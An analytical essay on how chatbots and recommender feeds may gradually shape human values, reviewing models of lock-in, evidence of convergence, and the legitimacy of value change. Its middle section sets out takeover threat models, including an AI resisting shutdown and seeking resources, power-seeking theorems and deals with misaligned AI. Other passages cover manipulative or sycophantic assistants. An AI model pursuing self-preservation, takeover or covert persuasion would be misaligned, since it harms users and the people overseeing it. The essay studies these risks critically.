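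But a short experiment could miss the part of the effect that builds up. Suppose a conversation shifts someone by 0.45, of which 0.44 fades within the hour and the other 0.01 fades by only 1% a day. With one conversation a day, the slow-fading part would reach 0.63 after 100 days and nearly 1.0 after a year. Researchers would need more than 150,000 people in each group to detect the 0.01 shift after one conversation, but only about 40 in each to detect the accumulated 0.63. Longer trials are therefore much more informative. The two described earlier, which tested eight weeks of covert persuasion and six months of altered feeds, found little build-up, but neither measured values.

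The model leaves out saturation, resistance and opposing influences, which would usually make the total smaller. The twentieth argument for ambition probably has less effect than the first. If each shift shrank in proportion as the total approached 1, a person with *s* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.95 would level off at about 0.5. People who notice the influence may also discount it or move the other way. Friends, employers and rival products push in other directions too. If each push of 0.05 were equally likely to go either way, the total would typically be about 0.16 from where it started.

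The model also keeps *s* and *r* fixed, but a system that learns from its users could become better at shifting their values. A feedback loop could in principle push *r* above 1, and the total would then never level off.

### When people and models learn from each other

Developers train chatbots on what people write and on how they rate replies. People pick up some of the chatbots' views, and developers then train new models on what those people write. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this feedback loop from model collapse, in which training on other models' output makes models lose information. Filtering out machine-written text reduces model collapse, but it doesn't help when AI has already influenced the thinking of the people who wrote the text.

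*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop entrenches existing values and beliefs, and could eventually lead a whole population to settle on false ones. In its mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. They also see the AI's estimate, and the AI receives theirs. Each of them combines these sources, giving more weight to the more confident ones. People mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates. They count the same evidence twice and become more confident, which makes the AI more confident, and so on.

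Let *N* be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. Trust of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and trust of 1 means treating it as equal to one's own. The group fails to reach the truth if:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old confidence is multiplied each time it passes from the AI to people and back. Each unit of the AI's confidence adds λ₂ to each person's confidence, and the AI then adds λ₁ times that amount to its own confidence for each of *N* − 1 people. The factor plays the same role as *r* in the accumulation model. If it is below 1, the confidence carried over from old evidence fades, and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, that confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group becomes ever more certain of a number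 that depends on early errors. When Qiu and colleagues set the factor to 0.9, their simulated groups approached the truth. At 1.1, all 15 groups settled on a false value.

With 100 people and one AI, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. Even so, a chatbot with millions of users isn't certain to cause it. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and an AI might do the same. If it averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would equal 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

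The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the group will be. The measurements in the model are independent and unbiased, so in a large group the early errors would mostly cancel out, and people might become overconfident in an answer that is nearly right. That overconfidence would be worse if the facts later changed, because the group would barely respond to new evidence. The model doesn't fit values well, since there may be no true number to estimate. The finding that applies best to values is that people could mistake their own views, repeated back to them, for independent support.

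Better training might reduce the double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to give less weight to reports that merely repeat an AI's earlier claims. In a simulated loop, the training reduced three measures of error, including drift, by 65% to 77% on average in one family of models and by 79% to 91% in another. Simulated people relayed the claims, so the result doesn't show how real users would respond.

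### Testing the lock-in hypothesis

To study the loop with opinions instead of numbers, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, different starting views on a contested question, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy acted as an authority. In each round, it read the other copies' views and summarized them, and the other copies then revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority.

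The views converged on all four questions the researchers tried. One question was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The copies began in two camps, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. An authority that averaged the group's views would have left them near 0.5, so the summaries or the copies' responses to them must have pushed in one direction. That could reflect a bias of this particular model. The copies also had no new evidence, friends or rival authorities to consult.

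Real people may keep more of their differences. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups took turns revising stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AIs kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

A single authority also makes convergence more likely. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates 5,000 users who choose among four initially similar models according to political fit. Each model then adapts to feedback from its own audience. If users care enough about fit and the models respond strongly enough to feedback, small differences grow until the models and their audiences are far apart. This divergence mostly stops when every model learns from the same pooled feedback. The same kind of loop could therefore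 produce one consensus or several hostile camps, depending on how people choose their AI and whose feedback it learns from.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They used AI to extract the concepts people mentioned and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They then measured the average distance between two randomly chosen concepts, concentrating on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

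If AI narrows people's ideas, the diversity of those ideas should fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also expected diversity to fall faster after OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern, though not for every change. Among the heaviest users, after adjusting for factors such as time and language, all six estimates were in the direction of less diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

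These results fit the hypothesis, but also other explanations. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, which would change the mix of topics without changing anyone's mind. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides the age of its training data, any of which might affect what people ask. The measure tracks which subjects people mention, not what they think about them, so two users who argue opposite sides on abortion look alike. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

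Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) also describe a tipping point in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*. Their model links people's thinking, data quality and AI ability, and if people rely on AI enough, all three shift into a state with little diversity. Like the simulation of political sorting, the model shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely.

### An assistant that lags behind its user

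A loop can also slow down changes that would otherwise happen. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. People's values change through random exploration, the influence of people around them and experience of what works in current conditions. The assistant pulls each user towards its estimate of their values. It updates this estimate as they change, but is always somewhat out of date.

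Suppose conditions change at a steady speed and a user's values follow. Leaving out other people's influence, the paper's equations imply that the values trail behind conditions by:

*delay* = (1 / *w*) × (1 + α / λ)

Here *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. With the paper's default settings for the user and the pull (*w* = 0.05, α = 0.1), the delays are:

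| Assistant | Delay in time steps |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Fast updating (λ = 0.5) | 24 |
| Default updating (λ = 0.1) | 40 |
| Slow updating (λ = 0.01) | 220 |

Faster updating therefore prevents most, but not all, of the delay. Even an assistant that updated completely at every step would be one step behind its user, which would make the delay 22 steps.

Sudden changes in conditions cause more trouble. In the simulations, people recovered most slowly when their assistants had a strong pull and updated slowly. After one extreme change, people with strongly anchored assistants remained poorly adapted but kept using them heavily. The paper calls this a "trust trap", because people have no reason to leave an assistant that is out of date in the same way they are. A sycophantic assistant makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch that appears.

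The paper calls these results value lock-in, but much of the effect is delay. When conditions change steadily, people with assistants change as fast as everyone else, but later. If conditions change suddenly and then stay still, people with assistants eventually catch up. The effect is more serious in a version of the model where institutions also adapt to people's values, because institutions and people then hold each other back. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, the default assistant slows change from a half to a third of the pace that outside conditions would otherwise produce.

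The proposed remedy is for the assistant to weaken its pull when its user's values no longer suit current conditions, but it would need to know which values do suit them. The model assumes that values should follow conditions. The paper accepts that this could be wrong, for example if society were drifting towards weaker protection of human rights, in which case anchoring might do some good. Nobody in the simulation dies or is born, so the results apply within a generation at most. The simulation also uses no data from real users, so the strength of the pull is an assumption, and a "step" could be a day or a year.

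### Are people becoming more alike?

If AI were already narrowing people's values, users should be growing more alike, and their writing is. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues, who analyzed 880,000 texts and found that writing had become more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that AI editing can also change meaning. They asked models from three companies to revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions had been small and gone in different directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

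In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on AI were much more likely to stay neutral. But participants with access to the AI chose how much to use it, so people without a firm opinion may have let it write more.

People's work can become more similar in wording without becoming more similar in ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a "random seed", an arbitrary starting number, used 42, a programmers' joke from a comic novel. The wording of the code had also become more similar, but Burtch found no such trend in how people approached the problems. However, on one of his two measures, approaches were slightly more similar in contests with more AI use.

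He suggests that people converge on the choices they leave to AI and stay diverse in the ones they make themselves. Kaggle rewards contestants for standing out, so people may delegate more elsewhere. If the same pattern holds for values, people who ask a chatbot to decide what is right are the most likely to converge. Such requests occur in a small share of conversations with Claude.

Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in the values of chatbot users, but their experiment could only have detected a large effect. The spread of users' positions around Schwartz's circle narrowed by 5 degrees relative to the readers, and the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 23 degrees or more.

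By the final task, people who had used a chatbot did vary less in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Relative to the readers, this variation fell by 39% of its original size. This doesn't mean that they came to favour the same values. The reason for the drop is unclear, because it appeared only after the average shift had faded. The evidence for convergence is therefore good for style, mixed for ideas and very limited for values.

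### Is there enough time?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to superintelligence as defined here.

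Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate. They conclude that AI's own contribution has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. This is a reason to shorten the forecast, but it also shows that their models can be badly wrong.

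Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a serious possibility.

Values usually change little in one or two years. Even a small shift of 0.2 standard deviations within two years would require adults to change about 14 times as fast as they usually do. Generational replacement would add little. If about 1% of a population is replaced each year, and the newcomers differ from those they replace by a whole standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.02 standard deviations in two years.

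The accumulation model gives a different view of the same problem. For a person with one exposure a day, it shows how large each shift must be to reach an eventual total of 0.2, and how long the total takes to get nine-tenths of the way there:

| Share surviving each day | Daily shift needed | Time to reach nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 1 day |
| 90% | 0.02 | 22 days |
| 99% | 0.002 | About 8 months |
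| 99.9% | 0.0002 | About 6 years |

Two years is therefore enough for small daily shifts to add up, if people keep most of each one. But in this model a change fades as quickly as it builds. One that takes eight months to reach nine-tenths of its full size would lose nine-tenths of that size within eight months of the person quitting the AI. The most persistent changes, which look most like capture, also build most slowly, so they would be furthest from their full size after two years. An AI that caused bigger daily shifts could speed this up, and so could changes in people's work or friendships that kept the new values in place.

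The exposure also began well before these forecasts. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and recommender feeds are much older. The twelve-year Dutch panel overlapped with the spread of those feeds, and its participants' values remained fairly stable. This is evidence against large effects on adults, though the study did not compare feed users with non-users. Today's teenagers may have had both feeds and chatbots for several of the years when their values were least settled.

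The time available also depends on what governments and companies do. Lifland and colleagues want them to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI. If they do, people will spend more years with systems that can influence them but are not superintelligent, unless they also limit how companies use those systems.

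## How does this compare with takeover and lock-in arguments?

Two older arguments dominate writing about catastrophic risks from AI. The takeover argument is that a misaligned superintelligence will seize control and human values will stop mattering. The lock-in argument is that advanced AI will allow some group to fix its values for a very long time. How much early value shaping matters depends partly on whether either of these happens. It would hardly matter after a hostile AI took over, but it would matter a great deal if it had influenced a group that then locked in its values.

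### The takeover argument

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the takeover argument to two theses associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, are useful for very different goals. A superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips might, without hating anyone, kill people to stop them switching it off, then turn their bodies into paperclips.

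In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's version, nobody gives an AI such a goal on purpose. Machine learning produces a complex mix of strange drives that happen to earn high reward in training, and these drives lead to disaster once the AI becomes more powerful or faces unfamiliar situations. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts this concern as real but considers it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make more powerful AIs safe.

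Critics also question whether most goals would lead an AI to seek power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a theorem by Turner and colleagues showing that, for most reward functions an AI might have, the best policy favours states that leave more options open. The philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney object that "most" depends on the probabilities one assigns to different reward functions. Companies don't pick an AI's goals at random, so real systems could be safer or more dangerous than the theorem suggests.

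The usual remedy for takeover is alignment, or giving an AI goals that match human ones. MacAskill has also proposed training AIs to be risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. In an example he gave the podcast host Rob Wiblin, an AI has an even chance of winning a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. An AI that valued every dollar equally would need at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt, but a risk-averse one might settle for far less. Such deals would not prevent a feed from changing its users, because a feed can do that without having any goals.

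Even successful alignment could be dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that the people who control an aligned AI might have more power than anyone can safely hold. They could use that power to make their own values permanent.

### The lock-in argument

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive work, would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. People could perfectly preserve a detailed statement of their values and build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

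MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research institute Forethought, illustrates how lock-in might work. In its example, one country or alliance dominates the world, writes a constitution, and trains an AGI to enforce it. It makes every police and military robot obey the constitution, and stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. Later AGIs might drift from the original goal as they learn, so the rulers periodically reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

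MacAskill argues that lock-in could happen even though values and regimes have always changed. In his view, they changed partly because rulers died and could not determine what the next generation would value, and AGI could remove both limits. Minds that run on computers need not age, and a regime could design new citizens to support it, so it wouldn't need to spy on them. Individuals might also make their own values permanent. A believer might alter her mind to make doubt impossible, and would then not want to undo the change.

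MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the long-term future is, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He also points out that an AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who calls the takeover a long-term disaster has to judge that civilisation worse than a human one, so the takeover argument also relies on comparing values.

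In 2022, MacAskill described another route to lock-in, in which cultures that are good at entrenching themselves gradually replace the rest. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but a billion years is still long enough to count as lock-in. Hanson's more troubling point is that, to prevent entrenchment, MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, and such a power could lock in values of its own.

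Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object that writers on these risks treat superintelligence as inevitable and draw attention away from present harms. Recent forecasts make superintelligence harder to dismiss, but AI's early influence on human values would be a concern even if superintelligence never arrived.

### Where early value shaping differs

| | Takeover | Lock-in | Early value shaping |
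|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Enough to defeat governments | Enough to run and police institutions without people | Perhaps no more than today's feeds and chatbots |
| Does the AI need goals of its own? | Yes | No, it can serve a group | No |
| Speed | Probably sudden | Years or decades to set up | Years to generations |
| Visibility | Obvious at the end, perhaps hidden before | Visible, though people may approve | Hard to notice |
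| Reversibility | Almost none | Almost none, by design | Probably good for most changes, unknown for the deepest |
| Usual remedy | Align AI or keep control of it | Spread power and keep options open | Change what systems optimise and monitor users' values |

Early value shaping has the lowest requirements and the least certain effects, but it could matter a lot if lock-in followed. Forethought, using a definition from Finnveden and colleagues, describes global value lock-in as a point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Influences on those actors just before that point could have effects long afterwards, even if they would otherwise have worn off.

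Suppose a country votes on whether a permanent constitution should protect AIs that may be conscious, and people vote yes if the weight they give to the welfare of others is above some threshold. If this weight follows a bell curve and 48% of voters are above the threshold, raising the average weight by 0.1 standard deviations increases support to 52% and changes the result. If only 30% are above it, the same shift increases support to about 34% and the vote still fails. A small shift in values therefore matters most when a decision is both close and permanent, and the shift needs to last only until the vote.

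In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a reason to care about such decisions even if humanity is likely to survive. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, but a surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1), while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. These figures are close to his own views, but he admits that improving a surviving future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe. He wants society to reach a state he calls viatopia, in which many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully. Society would not have to commit now to a particular ideal. Early value shaping could undermine this plan if it reduced the variety of moral views before people made those decisions.

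### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control gradually while keeping their values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the US, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, firms would need fewer workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Competition would also drive out firms that kept people in charge.

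In this account, no AI has to seek power, and each one might do exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems is not enough. They think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. People might be rich, at least at first, so economic growth could hide the loss.

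Unlike with value shaping, people would still want the same things but be less able to get them. The two processes could reinforce each other, because people who had come to value convenience more than having a say might not resist losing their say. Sharma and colleagues describe an intermediate case. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with autonomous AI. If the assistants pull the teams' work away from human values, and the teams win because they are faster, more and more important work will express values that people don't share. This could happen without anyone's own values changing.

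Kasirzadeh contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe of a takeover with an "accumulative" one. In her account, smaller harms such as manipulation by AI assistants, mass surveillance, job losses and declining trust weaken society over time, until a shock that a stronger society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Value shaping could be one of these harms, for example if it made people less willing to cooperate, but collapse could happen without it.

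In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would notice what was happening and organise, and that countries would adopt AI at different speeds, so the process could split, stall or reverse. He borrows an image from a history of warfare: technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. He is not optimistic, though. He thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from how societies react to the expected arrival of superintelligence, as well as from AI itself.

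This is a fair criticism, and it applies equally to simulations in which people passively absorb an AI's values. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies would make it harder by using their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore about whether opposition would form before people lost the ability to resist effectively.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models one way people could push back. When AI systems fail, people decide which to restore, and if they favour aligned ones, aligned AI spreads. This check weakens as AI becomes able to restore itself or too abundant for people to maintain. It also works only if people keep rewarding aligned behaviour. Value shaping could interfere with that, because a system that changed what its users approved of could win their support without serving the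 values they had before.

AI could also strengthen people's control. In an exchange in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, one side argues that human reasoning is now almost the only thing steering the future, so its share of influence will shrink as machines reason too. The other replies that a smaller share is not necessarily a loss, since AI will also improve human reasoning, and that anyone who expects a long-term problem must explain why the harms would outweigh this benefit. People were mostly better off after engines overtook human muscle, though the comparison is imperfect because people still decided what the engines were for.

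### Could an aligned superintelligence repair the damage?

AI's early influence on human values may matter little because people could undo it later. A chatbot that isn't superintelligent can't stop people from switching it off, regulating it or raising their children differently. If developers then build an aligned superintelligence, it could study what people wrote and did before AI influenced them, work out what had changed and help them reconsider. If that happens within a few years, AI may not have changed people's values much by then.

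In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that relying on aligned superintelligence makes sense for many problems, but that it could not solve all of them. Some problems arise before superintelligence can help, and some opportunities to solve them close early. Events before then can also affect who has access to its help and what they use it for. This last point matters especially for values, because people whose values have changed may ask it for different things.

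The claim that people could reverse the effects of weaker AI is mostly right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. Users of today's systems have lost neither. But people who can reverse these effects may not do so. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said people might struggle to take work back from AI because they might have no comparably efficient way to do that work and might not know whether things were going well. Changed values would make the second problem worse, since people would use them to judge how things were going.

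The claim about repair depends on what "aligned" means. Suppose years of using a feed have made Mira care more about status and less about her friends. The effect of an aligned AI on her new priorities would depend on what it was aligned with:

| What the AI follows | Likely effect on Mira's new priorities |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | They stay unless she asks for help changing them |
| Her present values | They stay, and the AI helps her gain status |
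| What she would value after careful reflection | They may change, if her reflection can escape the feed's influence |
| Her values before she used the feed | They go, along with anything worthwhile she has learned since |

Commercial incentives favour an AI that follows instructions, because customers pay for help with tasks. An AI that matched people's present values would carry over whatever influences had shaped those values. Only the last two kinds of AI would offer much hope of repair. Choosing between them requires a view about which changes were good, and years of using AI may have shaped the views of the people who choose. MacAskill expects AI to advise voters and heads of state on questions like this.

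This reply shows that an aligned AI wouldn't necessarily repair earlier damage to people's values, but it doesn't show that there will be much damage. An AI aligned with people's values in 1990 would have inherited the influence of television, schools and churches, and few people would call that a catastrophe. AI's influence is a special problem only if it is unusually large, or consistently favours AI systems or their owners. The experiments described earlier have not shown a lasting change in anyone's values. Most of the people who will make the main decisions in the next few years also became adults before chatbots were common.

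The hope of repairing people's values assumes that people can align or control a superintelligence at all, a weak point Greg Colbourn raised in a comment on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If they can't, nothing will repair their values, but they will have much worse problems. Early value shaping therefore matters most if AI does what people ask and they use it to make decisions they can't undo. It would then help to delay those decisions or make them temporary, so that people had time to discover that something had influenced them.

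### Could aligned AI corrupt people's values?

In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that an aligned AI could damage people's values while trying to help them. If so, an AI meant to repair such damage could add to it. Dai started from the fact that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them fail. He saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable, since people form them in a narrow range of circumstances.

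An AI might put people in situations so new, or give them so much power so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up. For example, a computer game might accidentally evolve creatures that seemed sentient, and a player's instincts would be a poor guide to whether it was right to switch the game off. An AI searching for what people most enjoyed might find an irresistible addiction. If people asked an AI for moral arguments, it might produce wrong but extremely persuasive ones.

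Dai also worried that people would use their AIs to manipulate each other. An AI can easily check whether it has persuaded someone, so it can learn to persuade by trial and error. Defence is harder, because an AI that protects someone has to tell manipulation apart from useful information. It could block all outside messages, but then the person it protects would learn nothing from other people. People with simple, fixed values would have an advantage because they could refuse every attempt to change their minds, while people who were unsure what was right would have to keep listening.

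Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. He argued that people can reason explicitly, which should help them notice when they are out of their depth, and that such reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But he thought it could be wrong for a long time first, and that perhaps only a few people would ever reach those answers. He suggested Nazism and cults as examples of people exploiting this weakness without AI.

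Later evidence partly supports each of them. Eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed people's political views, which suggests that people can resist moderate pressure. But in the large British study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so persuasive falsehoods of the kind Dai feared are easy to produce.

Shah agreed the problem was real. He hoped training the people who supervise AI would solve much of it. He saw deliberate manipulation as one of many ways competing AIs could do harm. Christiano replied that such training could help build a safe AI, but that ordinary people would then use it, and nobody could replace them with trained supervisors.

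Christiano also accepted that people behave badly in response to some inputs, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone. His disagreement with Dai, which he called mild, was about priorities. He worked on intent alignment, which means making an AI try to do what its user wants, and thought he could contribute most there. Putting intent alignment first makes sense for anyone who thinks takeover is likely, because an AI that isn't trying to help won't protect anybody's values. The case for the whole field to put off work on value shaping is weaker, since AI could start shaping values before intent alignment is solved. Seven years later, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai still listed dangers from the interaction of human nature and AI design among the problems he wanted others to recognise.

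Another commenter asked why an aligned AI would corrupt anyone, arguing that if its user objected to corruption, the AI would too, and that a superintelligence could foresee the danger. Dai replied that many users would not be very concerned about corruption, and neither would their AIs. Even an AI with a careful user would sometimes need to ask her what she valued, and the way it explained the question could change her answer. If it never took that risk, it might be unable to act. To proceed, it would have to know which ways of changing her mind were acceptable.

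## When is a change of values legitimate?

An AI that helps people work out what they value needs some account of which ways of changing their minds are acceptable. Nora Ammann extends this requirement to AI in general and calls it the Value Change Problem. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* bases it on three premises: people's values are malleable, some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and AI is increasingly able to affect how they change. AI systems should therefore avoid causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones.

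An assistant that held people to their current values could meet the first demand and fail the second. Ammann compares this to a society that stopped its members from taking up new pursuits, which most people would call authoritarian. She also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. This is a good case against active obstruction, but a weaker one against an app that never mentions opera, since its users can still go to one. The difference shrinks if the app chooses most of what they read and do.

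"Legitimate" describes how a change came about. Ammann borrows the word from political philosophy, where a government can come to power fairly and still govern badly. She looks at the process because a change of values also changes the standard for judging the result. If a woman who never wanted children becomes a devoted mother, her earlier and later selves may disagree about whether the change was good, but they could still agree about whether anyone forced or tricked her.

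### Who directs the change?

Ammann's main examples are Daniel and Elsa, who both come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely until he enjoys jazz. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Jazz is a taste more than a value in the sense used here, but that makes the comparison cleaner, because both people end up loving the same harmless thing. Whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must therefore lie in how she came to love it.

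Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up in any week. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then weakened the abilities she would have needed to leave. Ammann adds a third person, Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them many videos about it. Finley did not set out to like jazz, and the feed may have encouraged compulsive viewing, but it had far less power over Finley than the cult had over Elsa. Ammann considers this change partly legitimate, so legitimacy is a matter of degree under her test.

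A slower, more ordinary case is harder to judge. Suppose Mira has an assistant that suggests what to read, watch and do in her free time, and its developer scores it by the share of suggestions she accepts. At first she sings in a choir, reads history and goes to political meetings, and she cares about learning and about her town. She accepts running routes and career podcasts most reliably, so the assistant suggests more of them. Two years later she cares about little besides running and her career, and she is content. The assistant has never lied to her, and she could have switched it off at any time.

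Mira could have stopped the process at any time, but she did not direct it, and people rarely redirect something they haven't noticed. Ammann's test therefore counts against the assistant, though much less than against the cult. The test would allow an assistant to suggest new interests, argue with Mira or help her specialise, as long as she could see where its suggestions were leading and easily change course.

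### Changes people cannot stop, and promises they cannot keep

A change can fail this test and still be welcome. Some changes of values may be safe only if the person can't stop them partway. A woman with a gambling problem might want a clinic to keep her for a month even if she begs to leave after a week. If she would endorse the change both now and after careful reflection, her inability to stop it doesn't seem a good reason to call it unacceptable.

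Ammann sees the appeal of this objection but doubts that anyone can know what a person would endorse on reflection, or that there is only one answer. She accepts that her test would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that magically turned everyone against war, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved. She would rather miss these than risk much worse changes. That caution is sensible for an AI that talks to millions of people, because one mistake about what they would endorse could affect them all, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what would be wrong with the clinic.

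Consent in advance might replace the ability to stop, but it would let an earlier self bind a later one. Suppose someone is offered a million dollars for each pill she takes, and each pill makes her 1% more like a murderer. After one pill she will mind the next slightly less, so she could choose every step and still reach a point she would have refused at the start. She could protect herself by signing a contract that forbids a second pill, but her later self might want the pill and resent the contract.

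The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar conflict. A young Russian socialist who will one day inherit land signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, he tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. If he later begs her to revoke the document, Ammann's test doesn't settle what she should do, because it doesn't specify whether his younger or his older self has to be in control.

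An assistant could face the same problem. Mira might tell it on the first day to keep her singing even if she later objects, and two years later tell it to stop. It could reasonably remind her of the earlier instruction, ask whether she still wants to drop it, and obey her answer. But then the final decision rests with the later Mira, whom the assistant has helped to shape.

Consent to a treatment also doesn't legitimize every change in values it causes. Antidepressants can change what a person cares about by acting directly on the brain, and few people object if she chose to take them. But if the same drug made her psychotic, her consent would not make the resulting values legitimate, because she didn't foresee that change when she agreed to the treatment.

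### No one directs their own upbringing

Childhood is a problem for the view that a legitimate value must come from a process the person directed. Parents and teachers give children their first values before the children can direct much of that process, and the children, once grown, use those values to decide which others to adopt. Other people also influence adults' values. Leaders stir up nationalism for their own ends, and employers may encourage people to value career success beyond the money and enjoyment it brings.

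*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson about whether a person can give herself new values. If a new value follows from values she already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it came from chance or from other people, so it isn't her own doing. Tracing each value back to an earlier one leads to early childhood, when she was too young to choose her values.

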